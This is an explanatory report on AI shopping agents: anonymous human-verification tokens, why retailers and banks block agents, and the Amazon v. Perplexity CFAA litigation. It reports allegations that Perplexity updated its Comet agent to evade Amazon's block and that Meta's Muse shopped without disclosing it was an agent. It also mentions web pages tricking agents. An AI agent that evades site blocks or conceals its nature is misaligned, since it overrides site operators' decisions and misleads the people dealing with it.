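Tokens can limit how much one person does without revealing who they are. Suppose the bookshop gives each customer ten tokens a day, which expire at midnight, and the shoe shop accepts one token per visit. The customer's agent checks prices in the morning and places the order in the afternoon. These two visits use two tokens, and the shoe shop can't tell whether both were for the same person. A scalper who wants to make 5,000 visits a day needs the tokens of 500 people.

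Suppose the scalper fills the baskets on the third visit. The shop can end that visit, but seven tokens remain, and the shop won't recognise them as the scalper's when they arrive. Cloudflare illustrates this limitation with a client that has an allowance of 100 tokens, starts to misbehave after a session or two and keeps the rest. A smaller allowance limits the damage, but it can also be too small for honest agents. With ten tokens that work at any shop, an agent comparing prices at a dozen shops would run out before it finished.

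Cloudflare is helping to develop two newer designs intended to fix this. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials (ARC), the browser contacts the issuer once and derives a fixed number of proofs for each site from a single credential. Each proof contains a tag computed from a secret in the credential, the site, and a visit number from one to ten. An eleventh visit to the same site has to reuse a visit number, which produces a tag the site has already received. The agent comparing a dozen shops could then visit each one ten times.

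Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid balance. The visitor spends some credit, and the site returns a new token for the remainder. The site can't link the new token to the earlier one. If the visitor abuses the site, it can keep the remaining credit. Cloudflare says a client could use ACT to prove something like "I have a good history with this service" without revealing which user it is. Withholding credit is close to banning an anonymous person, although the person can start again if a new balance is easy to get.

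### Private Access Control Tokens

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with Mozilla (Firefox), Google (Chrome), Microsoft (Edge) and Shopify. According to Cloudflare, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, sites "with strong knowledge of 'personhood'" would issue anonymous tokens, which a visitor's browser could show to other sites as proof that a human is involved. Galilee, Papper and Galloni write in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that such a site may know the person from their login, purchase history or behaviour in an app, and that an agent can present the token elsewhere. The bookshop in the example above would be one of these sites.

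PACT closely resembles Privacy Pass. In both, a party that has checked a visitor vouches for them to a site that hasn't, without identifying them. A forum headline for *Cloudflare teams up with big browsers* (Claburn, 2026) called PACT "Next-Gen Privacy Pass". The two differ mainly in what the token is evidence of. A Privacy Pass token often shows that the visitor solved a challenge, which is weak evidence now that agents also solve many CAPTCHAs. PACT would rely on a site's long history with a customer, which is much harder to fake quickly.

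Search Engine Journal called the announcement opaque about how the system works, and the announcement leaves a gap that matters for agents. A token held in the customer's browser suits a local agent, which uses the same browser. With a cloud-hosted agent, the customer would have to pass tokens to Acme, which would then know which customer each token came from, even though the shop wouldn't. The announcement also overstates what the token shows. The token is evidence that the issuer knew a person when it signed the token, but that person may not be present when the agent uses it.

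The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* says PACT is meant to replace CAPTCHAs and forced logins. TechRadar's *Web browsers and Cloudflare team up to authenticate human traffic* puts the three browsers' combined market share at about 77% and concludes that PACT will probably reach most internet users. That reach also depends on sites issuing and accepting tokens, and the announcement doesn't include Apple's Safari.

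### Counting each person once

PACT doesn't obviously stop one person from collecting tokens several times. A scalper with accounts at ten issuers could get ten allowances. World, whose Orb devices scan people's irises, takes a stricter approach with AgentKit, which ties an agent to proof that a unique human is behind it.

Proof that each buyer is a different person helps a shop ration scarce goods. If a shop sells 1,000 pairs of limited-edition trainers at one pair per account, a scalper with 200 email addresses can buy 200 of them. Limiting sales to one pair per person reduces that to one. The shop still doesn't need names, because a credential can give each person a code that stays the same at that shop but is different on every other site.

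That protection requires more than PACT's. The issuer has to compare each new person with everyone who has already enrolled, which normally means taking some measurement of the body and having one system run the comparison. People must also be willing and able to go to a scanner. This seems out of proportion for a limited release of trainers, and even more so for reading product pages. It could be reasonable for something like a public benefit that each person may claim once, although a government would usually want the person's name as well.

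### What sites can use now

| Method | What the site learns about the person | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Nothing; it identifies the operator | In use, still a draft standard |
| Hashed User ID | Which of the operator's accounts is behind a request | Available to Cloudflare's customers since November |
| OAuth token exchange | Which account delegated, to which agent, for what | Standard since 2020; most agent systems don't use it, according to Darinor |
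| Privacy Pass | The visitor passed an issuer's check | Standard and in wide use |
| ARC and ACT | The visitor is within a limit or has credit left | In development |
| PACT | Another site knows the visitor as a person | Announced in June, with standardisation planned |
| AgentKit | A unique human is behind the agent | Offered by World |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | Not settled | Coalition announced in November |

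Cloudflare has accepted Privacy Pass tokens since 2019 and now handles billions a day, mostly for privacy relay services, which hide users' internet addresses. This shows that the cryptography works on a very large scale, but not that shops will accept tokens from agents. Galilee and colleagues already list PACT among open standards that anyone can implement, but the June announcement committed the companies only to developing it and submitting it for standardisation.

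### People without a token

Cloudflare itself raises the objection that a system that lets visitors prove things about themselves can become one that requires them to. A token might show today that a visitor solved a CAPTCHA, and later that they own an approved device or have an Apple or Google account. Requiring such proof would shut out people with older devices or less common systems. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* pointed out the same danger.

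This could happen without any site deciding to exclude anyone. Suppose a site receives 900,000 visits from people and 100,000 from unwanted bots. Then 90% of the people start presenting tokens, and the bots can't get any. That leaves 90,000 visits from people and 100,000 from bots without tokens, so the unwanted share of visits without tokens rises from 10% to nearly 53%. The site now has much better reason to block visitors without tokens, even though the people among them have done nothing differently.

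Cloudflare replies that sites already restrict access by blocking shared connections, demanding logins and telling people to try another browser. It expects more of this if nobody builds an alternative. Sites might require an account to see any content, which would end arrangements such as three free articles a month. Cloudflare proposes judging new methods by whether anyone, anywhere, could still build their own device and browser, use any operating system and get access to the web. It says "we should stop" if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

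The test is a good one, but Cloudflare doesn't say who would apply it. A shop that gets less fraud by accepting only tokens from two phone makers has no reason to apply it. Browser makers could do more by refusing to pass on requests for certain proofs, and Cloudflare wants the protocol to be narrow enough for browsers to limit abusive requests.

### Tracking

To ban someone, a site must be able to recognise them, and any code that allows this can also be used to track them. Cloudflare describes the conflict as a trilemma, in which a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new account. "Log in with" systems are decentralised and accountable, but they let a third party see what people do. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that makes the same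 party both anonymous and accountable.

Codes that differ for each site are a workable compromise for a shop. The shop can recognize a returning customer by the code but can't use it to match that customer to another shop's records. Two shops can still make the match if the customer gives both the same delivery address. The codes hide nothing from the operator, because Acme knows every site its cloud-hosted agent visits for a customer, whatever kind of token the agent shows.

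Cloudflare's best argument here is that a browser can show the customer what proof a site is requesting and refuse on their behalf, whereas a fingerprinting script collects data without requesting permission. But a site that accepts tokens can still collect fingerprints. Unless the tokens replace some of that collection, customers will face token requests in addition to the same fingerprinting.

### Selling and lending

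Tokens that nobody can link to a person are easy to sell. If a student sells the day's ten tokens to a scalper, the issuer can't detect the sale from the tokens, and they are still valid when the shop receives them.

Limits on each person's supply of tokens still raise the cost of abuse, while honest customers pay nothing. Whether that cost is enough to deter abuse depends on how much the abuse earns. Suppose tokens sell for €0.50 each. A scalper who needs 20 visits to get one pair of trainers pays €10 for tokens, but still makes €50 if the pair would otherwise resell at a profit of €60. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per message would lose money on every message that needed a token.

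Issuers could make tokens harder to sell by tying them to a key stored in the customer's device. This would interfere with delegation, because giving tokens to a cloud-hosted agent is also a transfer. A system that allows no transfers would stop both the student and Acme's customers. It could allow transfers only to named agents, but then the token would have to contain the agent's identity. That would make a customer who uses a little-known agent easier to identify.

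### Who may issue tokens

An issuer's tokens are useful only if sites trust the issuer. The companies best placed to know that someone is a person are those that already hold years of login and purchase records. PACT would use that data to vouch for people. It protects customers' privacy from the shop that accepts a token, but it depends on another company knowing them well.

Cloudflare's list of signed agents already raised the worry about gatekeepers. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* adds that the list requires a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes entries that stop sending traffic. With PACT, the person left out could be a customer instead of an operator. If no issuer will vouch for someone, they could lose access to many sites, whichever agent they use.

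Cloudflare agrees that no single gatekeeper should control participation, and wants sites to choose which issuers to trust and drop the poor ones. Unlinkable tokens make this difficult. If a shop finds that one in five visitors with a new issuer's tokens is abusive, it can stop trusting the issuer, but even if it reports the bad tokens, the issuer can't trace them to accounts. Cloudflare acknowledges that this lack of feedback makes it hard for new issuers to emerge. A cautious shop will therefore tend to accept tokens from a few large companies it already knows. Cloudflare says it doesn't yet fully know how to build the open system it wants.

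## Which websites refuse agents, and why

Signatures and tokens help an agent only at sites that allow agents, and in autumn 2026 many large companies didn't allow them. An agent's order for running shoes can fail because the shop bans agents, because it admits only agents whose operators have accepted its terms, or because a check meant for scrapers blocked the agent by accident. The customer may see the same stalled checkout in each case.

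The disputes followed the release of consumer agents such as Muse and Instinct. Cheq, a cybersecurity company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over the next 45 days, though from a small base (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*).

### Deliberate bans

Soon after Meta launched Muse in September, Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's shop from the assistant. Meta declined, and by 20 September Amazon was blocking Muse. Users who send Muse there get a pop-up message that the AI isn't authorised, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it.

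Signing Muse's requests would have addressed Amazon's complaint about disclosure, but Amazon would probably still have blocked the assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely. An Amazon spokesman said that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

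Users have reported that xAI's Grok, Instinct's agent and OpenAI's Dots can't use Amazon, according to an extract from The Verge on Slashdot. The block on agents was still in place on 10 November, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026). Amazon is also suing Perplexity over its Comet browser. AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* notes that eBay's user agreement explicitly bans "buy-for-me agents".

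Banks and brokers followed in October. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October that the bank wouldn't let outside agents operate inside customer accounts. Two days later Rick Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his firm was blocking agents that try to log in for clients. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, also cites a Financial Times report that Citigroup and Bank of America had imposed similar limits.

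By 13 November, JPMorgan was also stopping agents from shopping on other websites with credit cards that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A shop that accepts agents can therefore still lose a sale because the customer's bank declines the payment.

### Admission on terms

Yelp told TechCrunch in October that it allows only AI agents whose operators pay for its data licensing programme. Neely calls this "a price list, not a principle", since operators can get access by paying. A company with millions of users can spread the cost of a licence over all of them, but the fee is a serious obstacle for a small operator, such as someone running an open-source agent to find one restaurant.

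Publishers have been working on a way to state such terms automatically. Really Simple Licensing, published in December 2025, lets a site list usage rights and prices in a format that software can read. More than 1,500 organisations, including the Associated Press and The Guardian, have endorsed it, but TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, says it is unclear how many sites use it.

Schwab blocks agents that log in with a client's password, but it is testing an approved connection for traders' AI models. Schwab controls that connection's login, and the model can't move money. The trial began with one model, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

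### Accidental blocks

Walmart is the clearest case of an accidental block, because its human-verification checks interrupted Muse even though Walmart is Meta's partner. A partnership doesn't affect a bot detector until someone configures the detector to recognise the partner's agent.

Most cases are harder to classify. Users told The Verge that their agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, which suggested that those companies might be blocking agents without announcing it. A routine update to a bot detector could also have stopped them.

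It is unclear whether Delta Air Lines bans agents, although many reports say it does. The Verge wrote that Delta was preventing agents from booking tickets. But according to InternetUA, Delta told TechCrunch only that it has no integration for booking through third-party agents, and did not confirm that it was blocking any particular tool.

What an operator can do about a block depends on its cause. A signature can fix an accidental block if the site checks signatures, but it won't help if the site requires a licence fee or bans agents. Customers can at least learn from Amazon's pop-up that trying again is pointless, which they can't learn from a CAPTCHA.

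### Cloudflare's default

A site can also block agents by default, without its owner deciding to. Cloudflare scheduled new default settings for 15 September 2026. According to TinyFish, writing before that date, the defaults would block AI agents on pages that display ads, both for new sites and for existing free customers who had not adjusted their settings. They would also block crawlers that collect training data, but admit search crawlers. Owners could change the setting for each category.

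TinyFish argues that most people never change defaults, so Cloudflare's choice becomes the policy of much of the web. TinyFish has a commercial interest in open access, but the point is sound for small sites whose owners seldom look at their security settings. The rule is narrower than a general ban, since it would affect a recipe blog with banner ads but not an ad-free checkout page, and it does not change existing paying customers' settings.

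Cloudflare's default can also stop only the agents that Cloudflare recognises. In the FP-Agent study, Cloudflare's free controls missed six of seven agents. Unless those controls have improved since, the default mainly penalises agents that identify themselves.

### Account security

Banks and brokers say they refuse agents mostly for security reasons. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can usually do everything the customer can. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents use shared credentials and read information off the screen to move money, and called these methods unsafe. According to InternetUA, Wurster objects that once a client has given a chatbot their password, neither the client nor Schwab can fully control what it does.

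Meta responds that Muse never has access to passwords. The agent runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and a separate secure store holds the login details. TechSpot notes that this partly contradicts Amazon's account of Muse capturing credentials, but both could be true, because Meta's system can hold a password that the language model can't access. This makes it harder for a malicious web page to trick the model into revealing the password, but such a page could still trick an agent that has already logged in. A store of many customers' passwords is also an attractive target for thieves.

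The threat from automated attacks has also grown. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

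These findings give a bank good reason to be suspicious of automated logins. At the login page, an agent using a password its customer gave it can look much the same as a thief's software using a stolen one. But the agency's report describes attackers' tools, and it provides no evidence that customers' agents commit or enable attacks. It also doesn't show that banning agents would help much, since attackers ignore bans.

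The best reply to the security argument is that a company can offer agents a safer form of access, such as the delegation tokens described earlier. Schwab is building something similar, which makes its refusal easier to defend.

Other firms accept more risk. In May the brokerage Robinhood announced that investors could connect third-party agents to their accounts and let them trade shares and make credit card purchases without asking for approval each time. The announcement does not show how often agents will make expensive mistakes.

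Wurster says Schwab blocks a given agent perhaps 30 to 50 times a week, and concludes that few clients want to use agents this way. The numbers are weak evidence of that, because they include only the attempts Schwab recognised, and clients who know that Schwab blocks agents have little reason to try.

### Disputed purchases and liability

If an agent misreads its instructions and buys running shoes in size 24 instead of 42, it is unclear who should pay. The customer authorised the agent, the shop sent what the agent ordered, and the payment was valid. TinyFish points out that the card networks' public materials describe fraud monitoring and consumer protections for agent purchases, but no dispute category for an agent that misunderstood its user. A shop may worry that the customer will dispute the charge and it will lose both the payment and the cost of delivery.

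Several financial companies have responded with warnings and rules:

- American Express announced rules on AI in October, according to PYMNTS's *Amex Plans Job Cuts, Sets AI Rules as Gen Z Spending Jumps* (2026).
- Citi updated its online user agreement to caution customers against using third-party agents on its website and app, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), published on 20 November.
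- Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026), published four days later.

Barnum had already warned JPMorgan's customers that they might be liable for unwanted actions by agents they had given their login details to. If such terms are enforceable, a bank has less reason to ban agents, because its customers bear the losses instead.

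Payment companies can also cover some of the risk. Muse pays through Stripe's Link service and, according to Stacked Marketer's *The agent is now the customer, and search is keeping the conversation*, is the first agent covered by Link's purchase protections. It uses card numbers that work only once, but these don't stop it from ordering the wrong size.

Asking customers to confirm the basket would catch some of these mistakes and might not annoy them much. According to PYMNTS, 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout on a $300 purchase, and these consumers would have to look at the order then anyway.

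### Advertising, upgrades and idle deposits

Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers like Amazon to resist agents to keep control of human attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to promote add-on purchases. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue. A shopper looking for running shoes sees sponsored listings and suggestions for socks, while an agent told to find size 42 for under €100 can ignore both. Retailers would also lose information about what the customer looked at and rejected.

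Airlines have a similar reason to keep people on their own sites, where they can offer seat upgrades and extra luggage. Banks profit from customers who don't move their savings. Huxiu's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Citi and Bank of America worry about agents moving deposits to accounts that pay more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 1.5% interest on all of it would cost them about $24 billion a year.

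The $24 billion is an upper limit at that interest rate, because banks would pay that much only if they had to pay interest on every dollar. People keep some of this money in current accounts to pay bills. If agents forced banks to pay interest on a tenth of the deposits, the cost would be $2.4 billion.

Banks with this motive may also have sincere security concerns. Blocking agents protects customers when it prevents theft, but it costs them money when it keeps their savings in an account that pays no interest.

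Companies that refuse agents may also lose sales. In *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend someone else* (Ginzburg, 2026), the founder of an AI company argues that agents turned away by a site stop sending it customers, without complaining. The risk depends on the company. Many people will go to Amazon themselves if their agent can't, but they may never find a little-known shoe shop. In a survey by American Express, 62% of merchants expected shopping agents to have a moderate or significant effect on their business within a year.

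Ginzburg's argument is weaker for publishers. A shop that loses an ad view may still make a sale, but a news site may earn nothing when an agent reads and summarises its article. This makes Cloudflare's focus on pages with ads understandable, and it makes a licence fee a more natural solution for publishers than for shops.

### Server load

An agent that opens a dozen product pages to choose one pair of shoes puts about as much load on the server as a careful human shopper. In HUMAN Security's figures for 2025, training crawlers and scrapers accounted for nearly all AI-driven traffic, so blocking agents would do little to help an overloaded site.

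This could change if people leave agents running. An agent that checks a price every ten minutes makes 144 visits a day, and 10,000 such agents would make 1.44 million, possibly without a purchase. To reduce the load without turning away buyers, the shop could limit how often each agent visits or offer to send an alert when the price falls.

### Protecting a site's own assistant

Some companies that refuse outside agents have their own assistants. In May Amazon announced that Alexa for Shopping would replace an earlier assistant, Rufus, and answer queries typed into Amazon's search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon also offers Buy for Me, which buys other brands' products from those brands' own websites, much as Muse tried to do on Amazon. Amazon's position is consistent only if those brands are equally free to refuse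 Buy for Me.

Meta's position has a similar weakness. Meta objects when shops turn Muse away, but it restricted other companies' chatbots when it changed WhatsApp's policies. The European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into those changes.

Schwab introduced its assistant, Charley, in late September, a few weeks before Wurster announced the blocks. At first, Charley will handle information and administrative tasks, not trades, so it doesn't yet compete directly with an agent that buys shares. A broker can also reasonably prefer an assistant it has tested itself.

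But a company can have its own assistant and still work with others. When Walmart agreed in October 2025 to sell through ChatGPT, chief executive Doug McMillon presented the partnership and Walmart's assistant, Sparky, as parts of the same plan, according to Retail Brew's *AI agents are becoming a major e-commerce channel* (2025).

### Companies that let agents in

Shopify, which provides online storefronts for other merchants, has opened its network of shops to AI agents. It has less reason than Amazon to keep people looking at its pages, because it benefits when its merchants sell more, however the buyers arrive. But some of those merchants may not have chosen to accept agents. Neely reports that Google automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in checkout by agents, so a small shop can be open to agents by default, just as Cloudflare's settings can block them by default.

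Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers have agreed to let Meta's Muse use their sites. A year earlier, OpenAI made similar deals with Walmart, Shopify and Etsy over three weeks. Huxiu reports that Expedia is cooperating with agents, while its competitor Booking refuses them.

Separate deals become impractical as the number of companies grows. If 20 operators each wanted a connection to 5,000 shops, they would need 100,000 connections. With a shared standard, each company would build only one, or 5,020 in total. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open agent-to-business standard that could serve this purpose. A standard would make it cheaper for a shop to admit agents, but a shop that objects to losing ad revenue would still have reason to refuse.

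### Purpose-built interfaces and ordinary pages

An agent can read a site's ordinary pages and click its buttons as a person would, or it can use an interface the company built for software. Schwab's approved connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to data and tools. With such an interface, a shoe shop could accept an agent's request for size 42 shoes under €100 and return a list of matching pairs with prices.

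| | Ordinary page | Purpose-built interface |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Often the customer's password or an open session | A permission that the site issues and can withdraw |
| Available actions | Whatever the customer can do on the page | Only the actions the company has chosen to offer |
| Information | Text, images and buttons to interpret | Labelled data, such as size and price |
| Effect of a redesign | Can confuse the agent | None, if the interface stays the same |
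| Advertising | On the page, though the agent may ignore it | Only if the company builds it in |
| Agents admitted | Any that the site's defences let through | Those the company approves |

Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, tested agents in browsers and found that they still cannot use real sites reliably. Making pages accessible to people with disabilities, for instance by giving buttons accurate text labels, also helps agents. Zecchini, who began the research in November 2025, warns that the failures change with each model, so a task that agents failed in December may work now.

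An interface mainly gives the company more control. Wurster says that when AI models connect through MCP, "we have control over that entire experience". Schwab used that control to make its connection to Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors read-only, so advisers' agents can look up information but can't act on it.

This control can work against customers. A company has good reason to build an interface for placing orders, but less reason to build one for cancelling a subscription or finding a cheaper rival. The company can also admit only operators it has deals with, as Schwab did when it began its trial with one model. An agent using the ordinary page can try anything the customer could do there, including things the company would rather discourage.

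## Whose permission counts in contract and computer-access law

A company that doesn't want agents on its ordinary pages can forbid them in its terms of use. Suppose the shoe shop does this, and a customer tells Acme's agent to log in to their account and order the running shoes. The customer is allowed to enter the account and has given the agent permission to enter it too, but the shop has forbidden the agent from entering. Is the agent's access authorised?

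Contract law and computer-access law can differ on whose permission counts. Under contract law, the question is whether the customer broke a promise to the shop, and the usual consequence is a closed account or a claim for damages. Under computer-access laws, which legislators wrote to deal with hackers, entering a computer without authorisation may be a crime. Amazon relied on such laws when it sued Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, in November 2025. A US appeals court ruled against Amazon in August 2026 on the question of who enters Amazon's computers, without deciding whose permission they need.

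### What the terms forbid and whom they bind

Amazon prohibits "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). This wording is mainly about collecting data, so it is debatable whether it covers an agent that buys one pair of shoes. Newer terms are more specific. eBay bans "buy-for-me agents" by name, and Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

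On paper, requiring agents to identify themselves is milder than banning them. But identification makes them easier to block, so an operator that complies can't be sure of keeping its access.

Customers accept a shop's terms when they open an account. Amazon relies on this agreement in its pop-up for users of Meta's Muse, referring to conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A shop can close the account of a customer who uses a banned agent, but it would struggle to recover much money. Damages for breach of contract compensate for loss, and a customer who paid full price for a pair of shoes has caused the shop very little loss.

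Acme, the agent's operator, may never have agreed to the shop's terms, since its customers can use the agent there without Acme having an account. A contract normally binds only the parties to it, so the shop would have to show that Acme accepted the terms some other way, perhaps by using the site after learning of them, or sue Acme for inducing customers to break their contracts. These claims are harder to win than one against a customer, but winning one could stop the agent for all its users.

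Suing customers would also be unpopular. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) points out that Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of people who direct banned agents. Nothing in the court record suggests that Amazon has done this to anyone who uses Comet's agent.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents on Amazon's site. Perplexity agreed but later started again, according to SiliconANGLE. Before Perplexity released Comet in 2025, it received another warning that its AI products weren't allowed in Amazon's shop.

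PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes what Amazon alleges happened next. Amazon told Perplexity that all agents in its shop had to act transparently and that Comet's agent was not permitted there. Shevelenko replied for Perplexity that Comet wasn't "agentic", which contradicted the company's marketing. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customer accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that, according to Amazon, was designed to evade it.

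Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September. On 31 October its lawyer sent a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing Perplexity of using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. In its complaint, filed a few days later, Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

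Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying" and said Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the agent's user-agent string in the update, after Amazon had identified and blocked the agent.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win damages or an injunction under the part of the CFAA it relied on, Amazon has to prove that:

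- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer
- it did so without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do
- it obtained information by doing so
- the computer was a "protected" one, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce
- the resulting losses came to at least $5,000 within a year

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is in progress. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's losses were well above $5,000 because of the hours its staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

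The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected and certify that it had complied. The order had little practical effect because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

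Chesney relied on the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotional campaign, it had messages sent through Facebook to its users' friends, with the users' permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power Ventures carried on. The court held that Power Ventures needed permission from both the users and Facebook. Under that rule, the customer's consent wouldn't be enough for Acme's agent once the shop had told Acme to stay out.

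### How the appeals court reasoned

At the hearing in June, the judges wondered who was entering Amazon's computers. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

The court lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this made it the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026). Its main argument runs as follows:

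1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company.
2. Comet's agent is "a tool, not a person", so the agent can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. Accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it, such as a file or database. This definition comes from *Van Buren v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision of 2021.
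4. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser there exchanges data with Amazon's servers. The agent sends screenshots from the browser to Perplexity and receives instructions on what to do next.
5. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions don't by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers.
6. The user therefore accesses Amazon with the agent's help, and Amazon is unlikely to prove that Perplexity does.

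Smith supported this conclusion with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule matters even in a lawsuit between companies, because courts must read the CFAA the same way in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, a customer who asked the agent to buy something might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. Smith doubted that Congress had intended this.

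The fifth step is the most open to challenge. A hacker who takes over a stranger's computer and directs it to break into a bank's computers has surely accessed them, although the hacker's own computer never connects to the bank. Sending instructions can therefore amount to access. Unlike that stranger, Comet's user holds the account, chooses the task and wants the result. Smith allowed for access through instructions by leaving open whether other evidence could show that Perplexity controls the agent in a way that gives it entry to Amazon's servers.

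The court didn't overrule *Power Ventures*. Smith wrote that the judges in that case had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, and had spent most of their analysis on authorisation. Since Amazon was unlikely to prove access, the court didn't need to consider authorisation. Smith conceded that the earlier court's description of the facts implied access.

Perplexity had relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. The trial court found no access, partly because the extension was passive. Smith didn't consider this case a perfect match either, since Comet's agent appears to do more than collect data. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California defines access more broadly, but the court still had to decide who was responsible for the access.

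Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. It argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option, which the court considered too abstract to show that Amazon would lose customers. Amazon also cited security risks, but according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert couldn't fully replicate them. Only one risk in the expert's statement involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon.

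### What remains undecided

The ruling establishes only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence available at an early stage. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court didn't consider whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon's costs counted as losses under the CFAA. Smith also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

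On 18 August Amazon asked the court to rehear the case (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. According to Constantin, the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers do connect to Amazon's shop, the fourth step of Smith's argument would fail.

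### When the agent runs on the operator's server

Suppose Acme's agent is cloud-hosted, so a browser on Acme's server logs in to the customer's account and orders the shoes. The agent is still a tool and not a person, but Acme is a company whose computer connects directly to the shop. If a court decided on that basis that Acme was accessing the shop, Acme would need the shop's permission as well as the customer's under *Power Ventures*.

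The same order could therefore be outside the CFAA if the agent runs on a laptop but a federal offence if it runs in a data centre. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises AI companies that using the customer's device as the point of contact carries less risk under the CFAA, but warns that the ruling isn't a safe harbour.

A legal distinction that depends on where the browser runs gives operators a reason to favour local agents. Customers have little reason to care, since they get the same product either way. Wu argues that the distinction won't last, because operators are moving agents to their own servers.

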